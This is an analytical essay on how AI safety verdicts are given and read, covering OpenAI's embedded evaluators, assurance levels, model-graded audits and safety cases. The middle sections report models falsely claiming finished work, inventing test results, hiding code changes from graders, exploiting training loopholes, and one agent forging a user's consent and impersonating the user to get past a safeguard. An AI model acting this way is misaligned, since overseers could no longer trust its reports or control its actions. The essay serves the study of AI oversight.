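| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Despite these narrow assignments, ITPro began its report by saying the four would have access to OpenAI's labs "to ensure its AI models are doing as they should". An assessor can look for misbehaviour, but only OpenAI can change or withhold its models.

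Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out terms that do not include the power to block a release, and the descriptions of the other three assignments concern access, testing and publication. However, Transluce will give its complete findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can postpone a release, and it can take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. Transluce will not start until early December, and the terms do not require OpenAI to wait for the findings before it releases another model.

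Transluce will also study at least one model that only OpenAI's staff can use, but it is not allowed to publish results about such models. If it found that OpenAI's tests work well on three released models but miss frequent deception in the internal one, its public report could truthfully be favourable, and only the committee would read about the failure. This is a serious gap for outsiders because the Hugging Face attack involved an unreleased model. OpenAI can also ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, though Transluce can tell readers if this affected its conclusions.

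Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to statements reproduced in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or its own proof to report this. Apollo may report that OpenAI refused an attestation, and OpenAI cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as an essential part of the agreement.

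A favourable result from Apollo will still need careful wording. *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, a UA.News article relaying a TechCrunch report, describes the access as limited to agreed claims, specific models and set periods. A statement such as "Apollo found no attempts at subversion" would apply only within those limits, which a newspaper could easily leave out.

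Critics said the programme fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so the employee could not discuss a concern with Apollo without the company's knowledge. Transluce itself wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

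Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the quotation is OpenAI's. OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

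Some of the restrictions are reasonable. A company has to protect its secrets. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked for time to fix findings before publication, which makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit. But if an assessor's report appears after the repair, readers need to know whether the assessor tested the repaired system or only heard that the company had fixed it.

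### Reasonable and limited assurance

Accountants use two standard levels of assurance to tell readers how much work supports an opinion. Reasonable assurance, the usual level for a large company's annual accounts, requires enough evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely. The auditor then gives a positive opinion, for example that the accounts "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's finances. Limited assurance requires less work, mostly asking questions and checking whether the figures make sense together. The auditor then words the conclusion negatively, stating that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the accounts are materially wrong. An error is material if it could affect a reader's decisions.

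"Reasonable" is the higher level of assurance, though few people could guess that from the name. The level can make a large difference to what a clean result means. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a developer's safety controls have a serious fault. A thorough examination would find it 95% of the time and a lighter one 50% of the time, and neither raises false alarms. After a clean result, the chance of a hidden fault is about 1% with the thorough examination and 11% with the lighter one. A customer told only that "an independent assessor found no serious faults" can't tell which figure applies.

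METR's 2025 review of Anthropic has features of both reasonable and limited assurance. METR stated its opinion in a positive form, "we agree", which is typical of reasonable assurance, but some of its evidence was answers it could not verify, which is more typical of limited assurance. METR did not claim to provide either level. It described its methods in enough detail for readers to judge them, but a one-line citation of the review omits that detail.

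Accountants can also carry out a fixed list of checks and report the results without giving an opinion. An AI evaluator who supplies test scores without a verdict does much the same. If the developer then announces that outsiders have "validated" its model, the developer is adding an opinion that the evaluator never gave.

Even a well-worded opinion can disappoint readers who expect an audit to do more than it does, a problem accountants call the expectation gap. An auditor can give a clean opinion on the accounts of a company that is losing money quickly, as long as the accounts show the losses. A shareholder who takes that opinion as a sign of financial health has misunderstood what the auditor examined. The Americans who thought that the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs made a similar mistake.

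The remedy for an expectation gap depends on its cause. If an auditor did poor work, the auditor should do better. If auditing standards require too little, they need to change. If the public wants a guarantee that no audit could provide, the auditor has to explain the limits, as METR did in its footnote on GPT-5.6 Sol. These causes are often hard to tell apart in AI evaluations because there is no settled standard to compare the work with. Transluce plans to document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. This will help readers see what Transluce could and could not examine, but not how much testing is enough to support a favourable opinion.

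### The White House Accord and state law

On September 29, 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to monitor risks, set up internal controls and have outside auditors or evaluators assess whether those controls work. According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the accord does not define who may conduct these assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore both keep the commitment with assessments of very different quality.

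Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, as her Fortune article discloses. Stricter rules on who may assess an AI company would probably bring the firm business, so her proposed remedies call for some caution. They include minimum qualifications for assessors and, where appropriate, accreditation. Her business interest matters less for her claim that the accord leaves these terms undefined, since anyone can check the text.

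OpenAI has already linked its November programme to the accord, saying the programme supports its commitment to "independent assessments of our safety controls". Without a definition, it is unclear which parts of the programme count as independent assessments. METR's search for missed failures seems to fit well. Goodfire's work fits less well, because it is mainly meant to help OpenAI's researchers debug training runs and improve their models, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks like contract work.

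Desai argues that if an evaluator helped design a company's controls, its later assessment of them deserves scrutiny. If Goodfire helped correct a model's behaviour and then vouched for the model, it would be partly judging its own work, as Colonel Hawkins did before the Bay of Pigs. A company can reasonably hire Goodfire to find and fix faults, provided nobody later presents that work as an independent assessment.

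Desai also warns that customers may mistake a favourable report on a narrow scope for a broader endorsement. She wants reports to state which safeguards the assessor examined and what it excluded. As a sign of progress, she cites a joint offering from AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. It combines an established type of report on a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Regular retesting suits products that change often, though a developer could still release a new model the day after a test.

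As Desai describes the accord, a company's own teams deal with the risks that assessors identify, and an independent board committee oversees the findings and the response. The developer still decides whether a finding calls for more tests, repairs or a restricted release. An assessor under the accord therefore reports findings or recommends action, but does not authorise anything. A company that announced a release "following independent assessment" could easily give the impression that the assessor had authorised it.

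California's SB 53 empowers government bodies to verify what companies claim about their risk practices, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The report calls on California to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". One of its writers works at Transluce, which would probably benefit from this, and another has since joined Anthropic, which would be among the companies assessed.

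A government body with legal powers could be in a stronger position than Transluce, which has to ask OpenAI for any further access it wants. But SB 53 is mainly meant to produce evidence for future policy. When a company publishes its framework and reports its incidents, officials and the public have something to check. That does not mean an official has examined or approved the company's latest model, so a customer who reads "compliant with SB 53" as a safety certificate is mistaken.

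## AI models as givers and readers of readiness verdicts

When a coding agent (an AI model that writes and runs software on its own) finishes a job, it often makes a readiness statement about its own work, reporting that the job is done or that the code is "production-ready". Developers also have models grade other models before a release. Models read verdicts too, for instance when an agent has to decide whether an approval lets it go ahead, or whether to open a safety report before deploying something.

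Suppose the executive in the invented case asks an agent to connect the new model to customers' email, and the agent answers, "Done, all tests pass." He doesn't know what the tests covered, which is the familiar problem of scope, or whether the agent ran any tests at all.

### Claims that the work is done

Anthropic has published several measurements of how often its models misreport their own work. For the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic ran a classifier over training episodes to find final reports that contradicted what the model had done. In environments shared by several generations of models, it flagged 0.59% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. The classifier flags only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher.

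Anthropic has also asked models to summarise a coding session with failing tests and missing features. According to Digital Applied (2026), a blog that reviewed Anthropic's June 2026 system card, Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8.

Sonnet 4.6 therefore misreported its work in under half a percent of cases on one measure and in nearly two-thirds on the other. This is probably because it had nothing to hide in many training episodes but had something to hide in every session of the second test. The lower figure is accurate, but quoting it to vouch for Sonnet 4.6 would be little help to a manager reading a report on a failed job.

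The manager wants to know how often "done" is false, which also depends on how hard the work is. Suppose an agent falsely claims success after 5% of its failures. If it fails at 20 tasks in 100, it will say "done" 81 times and be wrong once. If the tasks are harder and it fails at 80 in 100, it will say "done" 24 times and be wrong four times, or one time in six. The agent is equally honest in both cases, but its "done" is much less reliable on the harder tasks, which are also the ones people are least able to check.

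Newer models seem to be more candid. On its Transparency Hub, which summarises its safety tests, Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude sometimes hid changes to its code from the automated grader during training so that the code would pass. Anthropic then asked models to summarise the work from records of these sessions, without asking about the hidden changes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned them 96.2% of the time, so about one summary in 26 omitted the fact a reviewer would most want to know. The models were summarising stored records, and they might be less forthcoming about a long task they had just finished.

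A report can also be true and leave out something important. In another test, Anthropic asked models to fix software when the fix was already on the computer, for example in an earlier change that somebody had reversed. Mythos 5.1 used the existing fix without disclosing it 70.1% of the time. "I've fixed the bug" would be accurate, because the fix works. But if a colleague had removed the same fix a month earlier, the person approving the release would want to know why.

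Sometimes a model invents the evidence for its verdict. In one session, an early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and produced two strategies. It wrote in its testing notes that "in my runs v2 wins decisively", although it had no means of running code. Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into English, and according to the translation, the model knew it had never run the test. A model produces these translations, so the evidence that Mythos knew this is weaker than the evidence that it never ran the test. Using the same tool, Anthropic also found cases where the model seemed to consider a caveat important but left it out of its answer.

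All these figures come from one company's tests of its own models, so they show little about other developers' agents. But METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed its misbehaviour, which suggests that the problem isn't confined to Claude.

### One model grading another

Models do nearly all the work in Anthropic's main alignment test, an automated behavioural audit. One model, the investigator, receives a short description of a scenario and acts it out with the model under test. It plays the user, writes the standing instructions, and either makes up the software tools' outputs or connects the model to real tools on an isolated computer. If a line of questioning leads nowhere, the investigator can rewind the conversation and try another. A second model, the judge, then reads the transcript and scores it for several dozen kinds of behaviour, including falsely claiming to have finished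 a task.

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran about 4,100 of these sessions from about 2,100 scenarios, most of them written by hand. Claude Mythos 5 and a variant of it without safeguards were the investigators, and Mythos 5 was also the judge.

The judge scores nearly every transcript for every behaviour, even unlikely ones, so a conversation about personal finances also gets a score for political propaganda. This makes the averages hard to interpret. A fault that scored 8 out of 10 in 50 sessions and 0 in all the others would average about 0.1, which looks negligible. Anthropic considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models, so the audit can support the claim that a model is better than the last one much more easily than the claim that it is safe.

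Anthropic sometimes names the test behind a claim, as when it called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date "on our automated behavioral audit". Anyone who repeats the claim without that phrase turns a test result into a general verdict.

Anthropic says the audit covers some things poorly, including very long tasks, groups of agents working together and conversations in languages other than English. A model may also notice flaws in the simulation and behave differently because of them. Outside evaluators, rather than Anthropic's own tests, caught the cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic disclosed in summer 2026 and a milder case in which Fable 5.1 read files outside its test environment. A clean audit therefore resembles an accountant's statement that "nothing has come to our attention" more than a positive opinion.

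The released product can also differ from the model in the main audit, so a verdict on the model alone does not apply to the product. Fable 5.1 has a safeguard that sends some requests in sensitive fields to older Claude models. When Anthropic audited Fable 5.1 with this safeguard on, it scored slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the older models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. The safeguard may still reduce the overall danger, since the older models are less capable of helping with an attack.

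### Judges that favour their own kind

A model that grades other models may be more lenient with some than with others. To test for this, Anthropic had Claude models grade transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, such as misleading output or unauthorised actions, and told them that the transcript came from either another instance of Claude or a different company's model. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient when told that the transcript came from Claude, but by only 0.1 points out of 10. It was the first model since Claude Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias of this kind.

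A bias this small would rarely change a verdict on a single transcript. It would largely cancel out when a judge compares two Claude models, since it would favour both. It matters more when comparing Claude with a competitor's model, or when a release depends on a fixed score and the model is close to that score. It didn't affect Mythos 5.1's audit, because the judge there was Mythos 5.

The test changes only what the grader believes about the author, so it can't detect blind spots that the two models share. If Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 learned from similar training to regard some bad habit as normal, Mythos 5 would overlook it whoever it believed the author was. A judge from another developer would be a better check on this.

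Anthropic also let Mythos 5 read many of the company's internal Slack channels and asked it whether a near-final draft of the alignment assessment was a fair account of what staff knew. Mythos 5 wrote that the draft was "accurate and unusually candid" but expressed reservations about what Anthropic had left out. For instance, staff had grouped the file incident with two similar observations that the draft did not describe individually. Anthropic published the review and replied that it needed third parties' approval to describe those two cases.

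The reviewer saw more than many human reviewers do, and an outsider can learn something from its reply. But it had also served as the audit's judge and one of its investigators, so it was partly reviewing its own work. Anthropic calls the exercise experimental. A system card that said only "an independent review found the assessment accurate" would have been seriously misleading.

Mythos 5 also pointed out that the audit had few scenarios for some rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic answered that no feasible number of sessions could characterise behaviour that rare. If a model did something dangerous once in 100,000 sessions, an audit of 4,100 sessions would miss it about 96% of the time. The investigators improve the odds of catching such behaviour by setting up situations that tempt the model, but they can only set up situations that somebody has thought of.

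A model's favourable verdict can also become outdated as other models improve. Anthropic has models search new training environments for ways to cheat before using them. It had tested some of its computer-use environments with older models, which missed certain loopholes, and it hadn't retested others after improving its checks. While training Mythos 5.1, it discovered that around half of these environments either rewarded cheating or left an opening for it. The earlier passes meant only that the models used at the time couldn't find the loopholes that the newer model could.

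### Confident answers and readers who can't check them

Readers have less time to learn how a model uses words like "unlikely" than they have with a human colleague, because the developer may replace the model within months, and its successor may express doubt differently.

Mythos 5.1, for example, declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 on a test of factual knowledge in 41 subjects, taken without internet access. As a result, it gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones. The two models had about the same net score, which Anthropic calculates by subtracting wrong answers from right ones.

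A net score, the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, can hide how often the answers it gives are wrong. A model that gets 78% right and 22% wrong has a net score of 56 points, and so does one that gets 70% right, gets 14% wrong and declines the rest. But 22% of the first model's answers are wrong, compared with about 17% of the second's. A releasing party who learned to trust the second model's answers and then switched to the first would make more mistakes without seeing any change in tone.

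People notice such mistakes only if they know the subject. Anthropic reports that when experts tested whether Claude Opus 5.5 could help develop novel weapons, the model made scientific errors that users without expertise in the field did not notice. It also sometimes misrepresented research because it relied on papers' abstracts. Anthropic gives no rate for either problem on its Transparency Hub, so the finding is only qualitative. Still, it is a warning for product executives, who may ask a model to summarise a safety evaluation because they can't assess it themselves.

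The people who set up a model can also influence its verdicts. Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to assert claims it believed were false when its standing instructions called for them, if it judged the claims fairly harmless. Anthropic's examples include the claim that the moon landing was faked. The model might well refuse to call an untested product safe, but a product team that wrote "always describe releases positively" into those instructions could get a more favourable summary than the evidence supports, and readers of the summary would not see the instruction.

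### Approvals that a model invents or accepts

Many systems require a person's approval before an agent may do something drastic. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1 and found rare cases in which the model supplied the approval itself. In one, Fable 5.1 needed computing power that a deletion would free, but a check required the user's explicit consent first. The model passed the check by inventing a quotation and attributing it to the user.

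In another case, the user told Fable 5.1 to "post" a code review. A second agent, working under Fable 5.1, refused to post it without a direct order from the user, and Fable 5.1 inferred that the agent did not accept another agent's message as consent. Fable 5.1 then started a new agent, claiming at the start of its instruction that the message came from the user and falsely adding that the user had written the review. A safeguard blocked the command.

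The agent that refused read carefully enough to notice that a message reporting an approval is not the approval itself, a distinction that the product manager in the variant of the invented case ignored. Other models are less strict. In the automated audit, Mythos 5.1 was more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authority that it could not verify, and then to do things it would otherwise have declined.

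Anthropic found models working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, and believes Fable 5.1 does this less often than Mythos 5. The monitoring may have missed some cases. Even at a rate of one in 10,000, an agent that carried out a million actions would do this about 100 times. A developer that accepts typed text as a sign-off should therefore expect an occasional forgery, which later readers of the record could not distinguish from a real sign-off.

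### Whether a model reads the safety report

The executive in the invented case released the model without finding out what the lead's team had tested. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting* (Tafveez, 2026) examined whether AI models would make a similar mistake. In the experiment, a model plays a professional with a deployment decision to make, such as a clinical director considering a new emergency triage assistant. The model can read a safety report first or deploy at once.

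A successful deployment earns 100 points, a failure after launch loses 150, and a cancelled deployment earns nothing. The model is told how often such reports contain problems (10%, 40% or 70% of the time), how serious the problems have usually been, and how many points will be deducted for reading the report, from 0 to 60. In another version, asking for the report may trigger a mandatory review that could cancel the project. Tafveez ran 900 scenarios from five fields, five times each, on four models.

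| Model | Read the report, overall | When past problems were negligible | When they were severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 85% | nearly 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 51% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 39% | nearly 100% |
| o3 | 48% | 15% | 89% |

The likelihood of a problem mattered much less than its severity. When the likelihood rose from 10% to 70%, Sonnet 4.6 read the report 21 percentage points more often, GPT-5.5 14 points and o3 13 points. Opus 4.8 read nearly every report regardless of the likelihood. Tafveez finds the weak effect of likelihood notable because the models nearly always justified their choices by weighing drawbacks against benefits, and often cited the probability. The models were given the probability as a number, so a misunderstood word can't explain why it mattered so little.

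But the payoffs may explain much of it. Suppose that a serious problem exists with probability *p*, that it would cause a failure, and that the model would cancel the launch if it found the problem. Skipping the report then earns 100 − 250*p* points on average. If reading it deducts *c* points, reading earns 100 − 100*p* − *c* on average. Reading is better whenever *c* is below 150*p*, which is 15 points at a probability of 10% and 105 points at 70%. The report is worth reading at either probability if the deduction is 0 or 10 points, so the better choice depends on the probability only at 30 and 60 points. If the problem would be trivial, the report is never worth a deduction, because the launch would go ahead anyway.

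If half of the severity levels count as serious, an agent that calculated perfectly would read the report only 25 percentage points more often at a probability of 70% than at 10%. Sonnet 4.6 came close to that difference. The prompts don't give the chance that a problem leads to a failure, so nobody can say exactly which choices were correct, but the models' weak response to probability is poor evidence that they ignored it.

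By the same calculation, Opus 4.8 often wasted points reading reports that probably contained nothing worse than a mislabelled setting, and o3's selective reading may have been closer to the best strategy. Whether o3 was also the less safe model depends on whether a 150-point penalty adequately reflects the harm of a failure. If a triage assistant fails, patients bear most of the harm, and someone who counted that harm in full would read more reports than the points alone justify.

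### Cost and the wish not to know

People sometimes avoid information because it would oblige them to act, which economists call strategic ignorance. A releasing party might prefer a bare "ready" for this reason. Tafveez used 50 selected scenarios to test whether models behave this way, separating the effort of reading from the duties that follow.

When reading carried no penalty and created no duties, all four models always read the material. A 60-point penalty for reading reduced the rate to 72% for Opus 4.8, 33% for GPT-5.5, 32% for Sonnet 4.6 and 18% for o3. A duty to fix any problem they found had much less effect. Without the penalty, this duty reduced o3's rate to 86% and Sonnet 4.6's to 96%, and didn't affect the others. When the prompt added that the duty might delay or cancel the project, o3's rate fell to 40%. So o3 seems to have skipped the material more to protect the launch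 than to avoid the work of fixing problems.

Mentioning a duty made GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 more willing to pay for the material. Tafveez suggests that the mention may have made reading look like part of the procedure. He chose some of the scenarios because models had skipped the evidence in them before, so the percentages don't describe models in general, but the comparisons between conditions are more reliable. None of the models said they skipped the evidence because they didn't want to know, though they could have had that reason without stating it.

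The way the evidence was described also mattered in close cases. Tafveez took 25 scenarios per model in which the model had read vague "background materials" less often than a named report, and described the evidence as a report instead. Between 48% and 80% of the decisions to skip the evidence changed, depending on the model, although the prompt added no information about the risk. The models often did not mention this change when they explained their decisions.

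Reading the report was usually enough to stop a dangerous launch. When the finding called for a halt, both Claude models always halted, GPT-5.5 did so 94% of the time, and o3 88%. When the models chose to launch with a partial fix, a second AI model classified most of the fixes as vague for every model except Sonnet 4.6. The rate for o3 was 94%. A promise to "monitor the situation" is vague because nobody could later check whether the model had kept it. A specific fix would be to launch to 5% of users and withdraw the product if errors exceeded 2%. These classifications are approximate, since the classifier agreed with one human coder 81% of the time and with another only 68%.

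### How closely this resembles a real release

The scenarios indicate to the model that a report may exist, but they include no statement from an assessor that the system is "ready", so the experiment doesn't show whether that word would make a model less likely to open the report. Tafveez has published his code, so another researcher could add such a statement to half of the scenarios and compare the results.

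The forced choice also leaves out an option that a real releasing party has, which is to cancel the launch without reading anything. Under the same assumptions as before, if the chance of a serious problem is 70% and reading the report deducts 60 points, a model loses 30 points on average by reading it and 75 by skipping it. Cancelling immediately would lose nothing, but the model can cancel only after reading the report. A model that skips the report here has chosen the worse of two losing options, but we don't know whether it would have cancelled immediately if it could.

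Real consequences are also harder to compare than points. Reading an evaluation might take an executive two hours and delay a launch by a day, and nobody tells him in advance how likely it is to contain bad news. But he can lose his job over a failure, while the model loses only points in a single exchange that it may recognise as a test.

Perhaps the greatest difference is that in Tafveez's prompts the models are explicitly offered the evidence and asked for a decision about it, so they never had to notice that something was missing. In the invented case, no one asked the executive whether he wanted to see the test results before launching. He would have had to think of the question himself, and being told that the model was ready gave him no reason to.

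## Sign-offs that state their conditions and scope

The evaluation lead knew what her team had tested, what it had left out and which filter had to stay on, and she could have put this in writing even though the executive never asked. Safety-critical industries have long recorded such information in safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) ties a safety case to deployment "in a given way", and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties it to "a given context". On either account, a safety case can't simply call a model "ready" without specifying how or in what context it will be used.

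### How a safety case fits together

A safety case begins with a top claim. For the hypothetical trial with employees, the claim could be that the assistant has less than a 1% chance of causing serious harm within 90 days.

The context specifies what the claim covers. Here it would identify the model version and the filter, state that only 2,000 employees will use the model and that search is its only tool, and define serious harm as a death, a serious injury or a loss above $1 million. Without it, the same sentence could be true of the trial but false of a public release.

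The next step is to state sub-claims that together support the top claim. Suppose the lead's team thinks the assistant could cause serious harm in three ways: by helping an employee plan an attack, giving dangerous advice that someone follows, or leaking confidential information through a search. If the team can show that the chances are at most 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.3%, the chance that any of them happens is at most 0.9%, even if they are connected. But this supports the top claim only if all other routes to serious harm together add less than 0.1%. The team has to argue for that too, which is easy to forget because each sub-claim looks complete on its own.

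Each sub-claim then needs evidence and a reason to think the evidence is relevant. The filter might block nearly all of a thousand typed requests for help with weapons, but that supports the first sub-claim only if a malicious employee would ask in similar ways.

Finally, the author states the doubts that could defeat the argument, which safety engineers call defeaters. The lead might write that her team tried few long conversations. She would then have to run more tests or estimate the remaining risk, and the executive would have to accept that risk knowingly. Apollo Research similarly plans for its reports on OpenAI to include the questions it couldn't assess, according to a statement Mowshowitz quotes.

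### The lead's message, rewritten

A sign-off can be much shorter than a safety case and still state its main limits. In this invented version of the lead's message, the last column gives the question each entry would have settled.

| Field | What the lead writes (invented) | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Model and safeguards | Build 212, with version 7 of the request filter switched on | Which system the team tested |
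| Users and tools | Up to 2,000 employees, with search only. Not tested: customers, web browsing, email, running code | What the model is ready for |
| Claim | 0.3–0.9% chance of a death, serious injury or loss above $1 million within 90 days | How safe "ready" means |
| Conditions | The filter stays on (the security engineer checks daily). Only employees have access (IT checks weekly) | What has to remain true, and who would notice if it didn't |
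| Expiry and withdrawal | Expires after 90 days, or on any change to the model, filter, tools or user group. Withdrawn after any serious incident | When the verdict stops applying |
| Dissent | One of six testers puts the chance as high as 3%, because the team tried few long conversations | Whether the assessors agree |
| Force | Recommends the employee trial and authorises nothing. The product executive decides and signs separately | Who is responsible for the release |

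With this message, the executive could not have honestly claimed that the evaluators had approved his launch. The tools he added are all on its list of untested tools, and adding any of them would have ended the sign-off. He still had the authority to release the model, but he would have had to do so in his own name.

The figure is in the claim itself because the survey volunteers understood probabilities much better when they didn't have to look them up. The entry for untested uses also matters more than it may seem. Ziosi and colleagues point out that decision-makers have to look beyond a system's intended uses, and that most organisations do not systematically list how people could misuse it.

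Naming someone to check each condition can reduce the risk considerably. Suppose the chance of serious harm is 0.6% while the filter is on and 10% if someone switches it off, and there is a 5% chance that someone does so during the trial. The overall chance of serious harm is then 0.95 × 0.6% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 1.1%, nearly double the figure for a working filter. If daily checks caught a lapse early enough to cut the 10% to 1%, the overall chance would fall to about 0.6%. Unless somebody enforces the condition, an executive will underestimate the risk by reading a conditional estimate as an overall one, as Kennedy's advisers could have done with "fair chance".

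A longer message also gives a hurried manager more to cut. The lead can reduce this risk by writing the short version herself, for example "Recommended for the employee trial with search only; void for any other users or tools." Anyone who shortens that to "ready" has to delete limits from the sentence itself, which is harder to do innocently than leaving out an attachment.

The lead can use the form to list what she chose not to test, but not risks that nobody on the team thought of. A neatly completed form may make the executive forget that such risks exist. The form also can't show that her figures are right.

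### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which it argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and an awareness of its own situation to do such harm. It used test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

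Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined this argument from outside DeepMind. After three months they still could not tell whether the safety case had informed the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 or was only research. The model card cites the case, which suggests it played a part in the decision. But DeepMind's safety framework, published later, describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory and its misalignment thresholds as illustrative.

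This is the same problem of force as in the lead's message, but in a much more sophisticated document. Researchers can publish an exploratory argument with large gaps so that others can find them, but anyone who relies on that argument to release a model has to close the gaps or accept the risk they leave. A reader of the model card needs to know whether DeepMind was exploring the argument or relying on it for the release.

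The reviewers had similar trouble with the scope. The top claim in the published diagram is that even a misaligned "AI model X in deployment Y" could not cause severe harm. X and Y are placeholders, and elsewhere in the paper DeepMind often limits the claim to severe harm through scheming. The abstract also uses the more cautious "almost certainly incapable" instead of "could not". DeepMind did not define severe harm, so the reviewers had to adopt their own definition, which included any single incident causing more than $1 billion in losses.

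The reviewers also could not establish whether "model" meant the language model alone or included its tools, memory and guardrails. The case covered "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or across Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. DeepMind expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months, but did not tie this to a measurable limit. The reviewers considered this a particular weakness because the case depended on the model lacking awareness of its situation, which DeepMind would be working to increase because it also makes a model more useful.

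DeepMind's staff may have known exactly which deployment they meant, but the reviewers had limited contact with them. The reviewers could raise these questions only because DeepMind had published its argument, which they found more explicit than most public justifications for deploying a frontier model.

### Whether the decision-maker understands the case

A complete safety case helps little if the executive doesn't understand it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and four others, 2026) argues that this is a growing danger. Writing a good safety case used to show that its authors understood the system. Now people work under greater time pressure and can have an AI model produce a coherent document that nobody has thought through.

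The paper proposes two additional documents. In an Understanding Basis, experts explain why their knowledge is sufficient for a particular decision, including which simplifications they relied on and whether their argument is consistent with knowledge from other fields. In a Personal Understanding Statement, the decision-maker claims to understand enough to decide. The claim covers the safety argument, the system and its setting, the consequences of a wrong decision, and why this is the right decision to be making at all.

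To support this claim, the decision-maker has to reason through the argument, explain it in their own words, predict how it would change in different circumstances, challenge it, and say how they would revise it. Proposed tests include defending the case without help from an AI model and finding the flaw in a plausible piece of AI-generated reasoning. The decision-maker may rely on someone else's understanding, but has to say where and why.

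The decision-maker also keeps a register of what they don't understand and whether the decision depends on it. The executive in the invented case might not know how the filter recognises a dangerous request, which would be acceptable if his decision depended only on how often the filter works. He would also have had to record that he didn't know whether anyone had tested the model with customers' email. Because his decision depended on that, he would have had to find out, justify relying on someone else or hold back the release.

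Barrett and colleagues tried the method in a 12-week role-play. Four people acted as safety experts and decision-makers for RobotCorp, an imaginary company whose robots work beside people. Its chief executive wanted to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. The company required a very low risk of physical harm and less than $10 million in losses from faulty code.

The team first considered building on DeepMind's safety case, but it covered only severe harm from Google's internal use. The reviewers defined severe losses as those starting at a hundred times RobotCorp's limit. Even if DeepMind were right that its model would not cause a billion-dollar disaster, RobotCorp would have no assurance against a $50 million loss. The paper recommends that developers supply safety cases that their customers can build on.

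The team then narrowed the proposal from general use to a coding agent for product developers, and added controls. In the end, it decided only whether to invest in more controls and evidence, not whether to deploy. The lead and the executive might have reached a similar compromise if she had sent him an argument they could discuss instead of a verdict to forward.

Writing the personal statements also made team members admit gaps in their understanding of a case they had worked on themselves. This is the most encouraging result for forms, but the team was small and had support from the method's developer. There was also no comparison group, so ordinary safety work might have exposed the same gaps. The team designed tests of a decision-maker's understanding but did not try them out, so nobody yet knows whether passing them leads to better decisions.

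It is also unclear how far a chief executive can reasonably defer to others. The paper describes a chain in which the chief executive relies on the head of technology, who relies on the head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. If each wrote "I trust the person below me", the result would look much like the Nimrod sign-off.

### OpenAI's rules for continuing a training run

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI wrote that "structured safety documentation should be required" before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, though OpenAI acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability.

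Several of OpenAI's guidelines resemble fields in the lead's rewritten message. According to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague from outside the group that wrote the case prepares a dissent report with an independent risk estimate, and the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. OpenAI also wants a plan for immediately pausing every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

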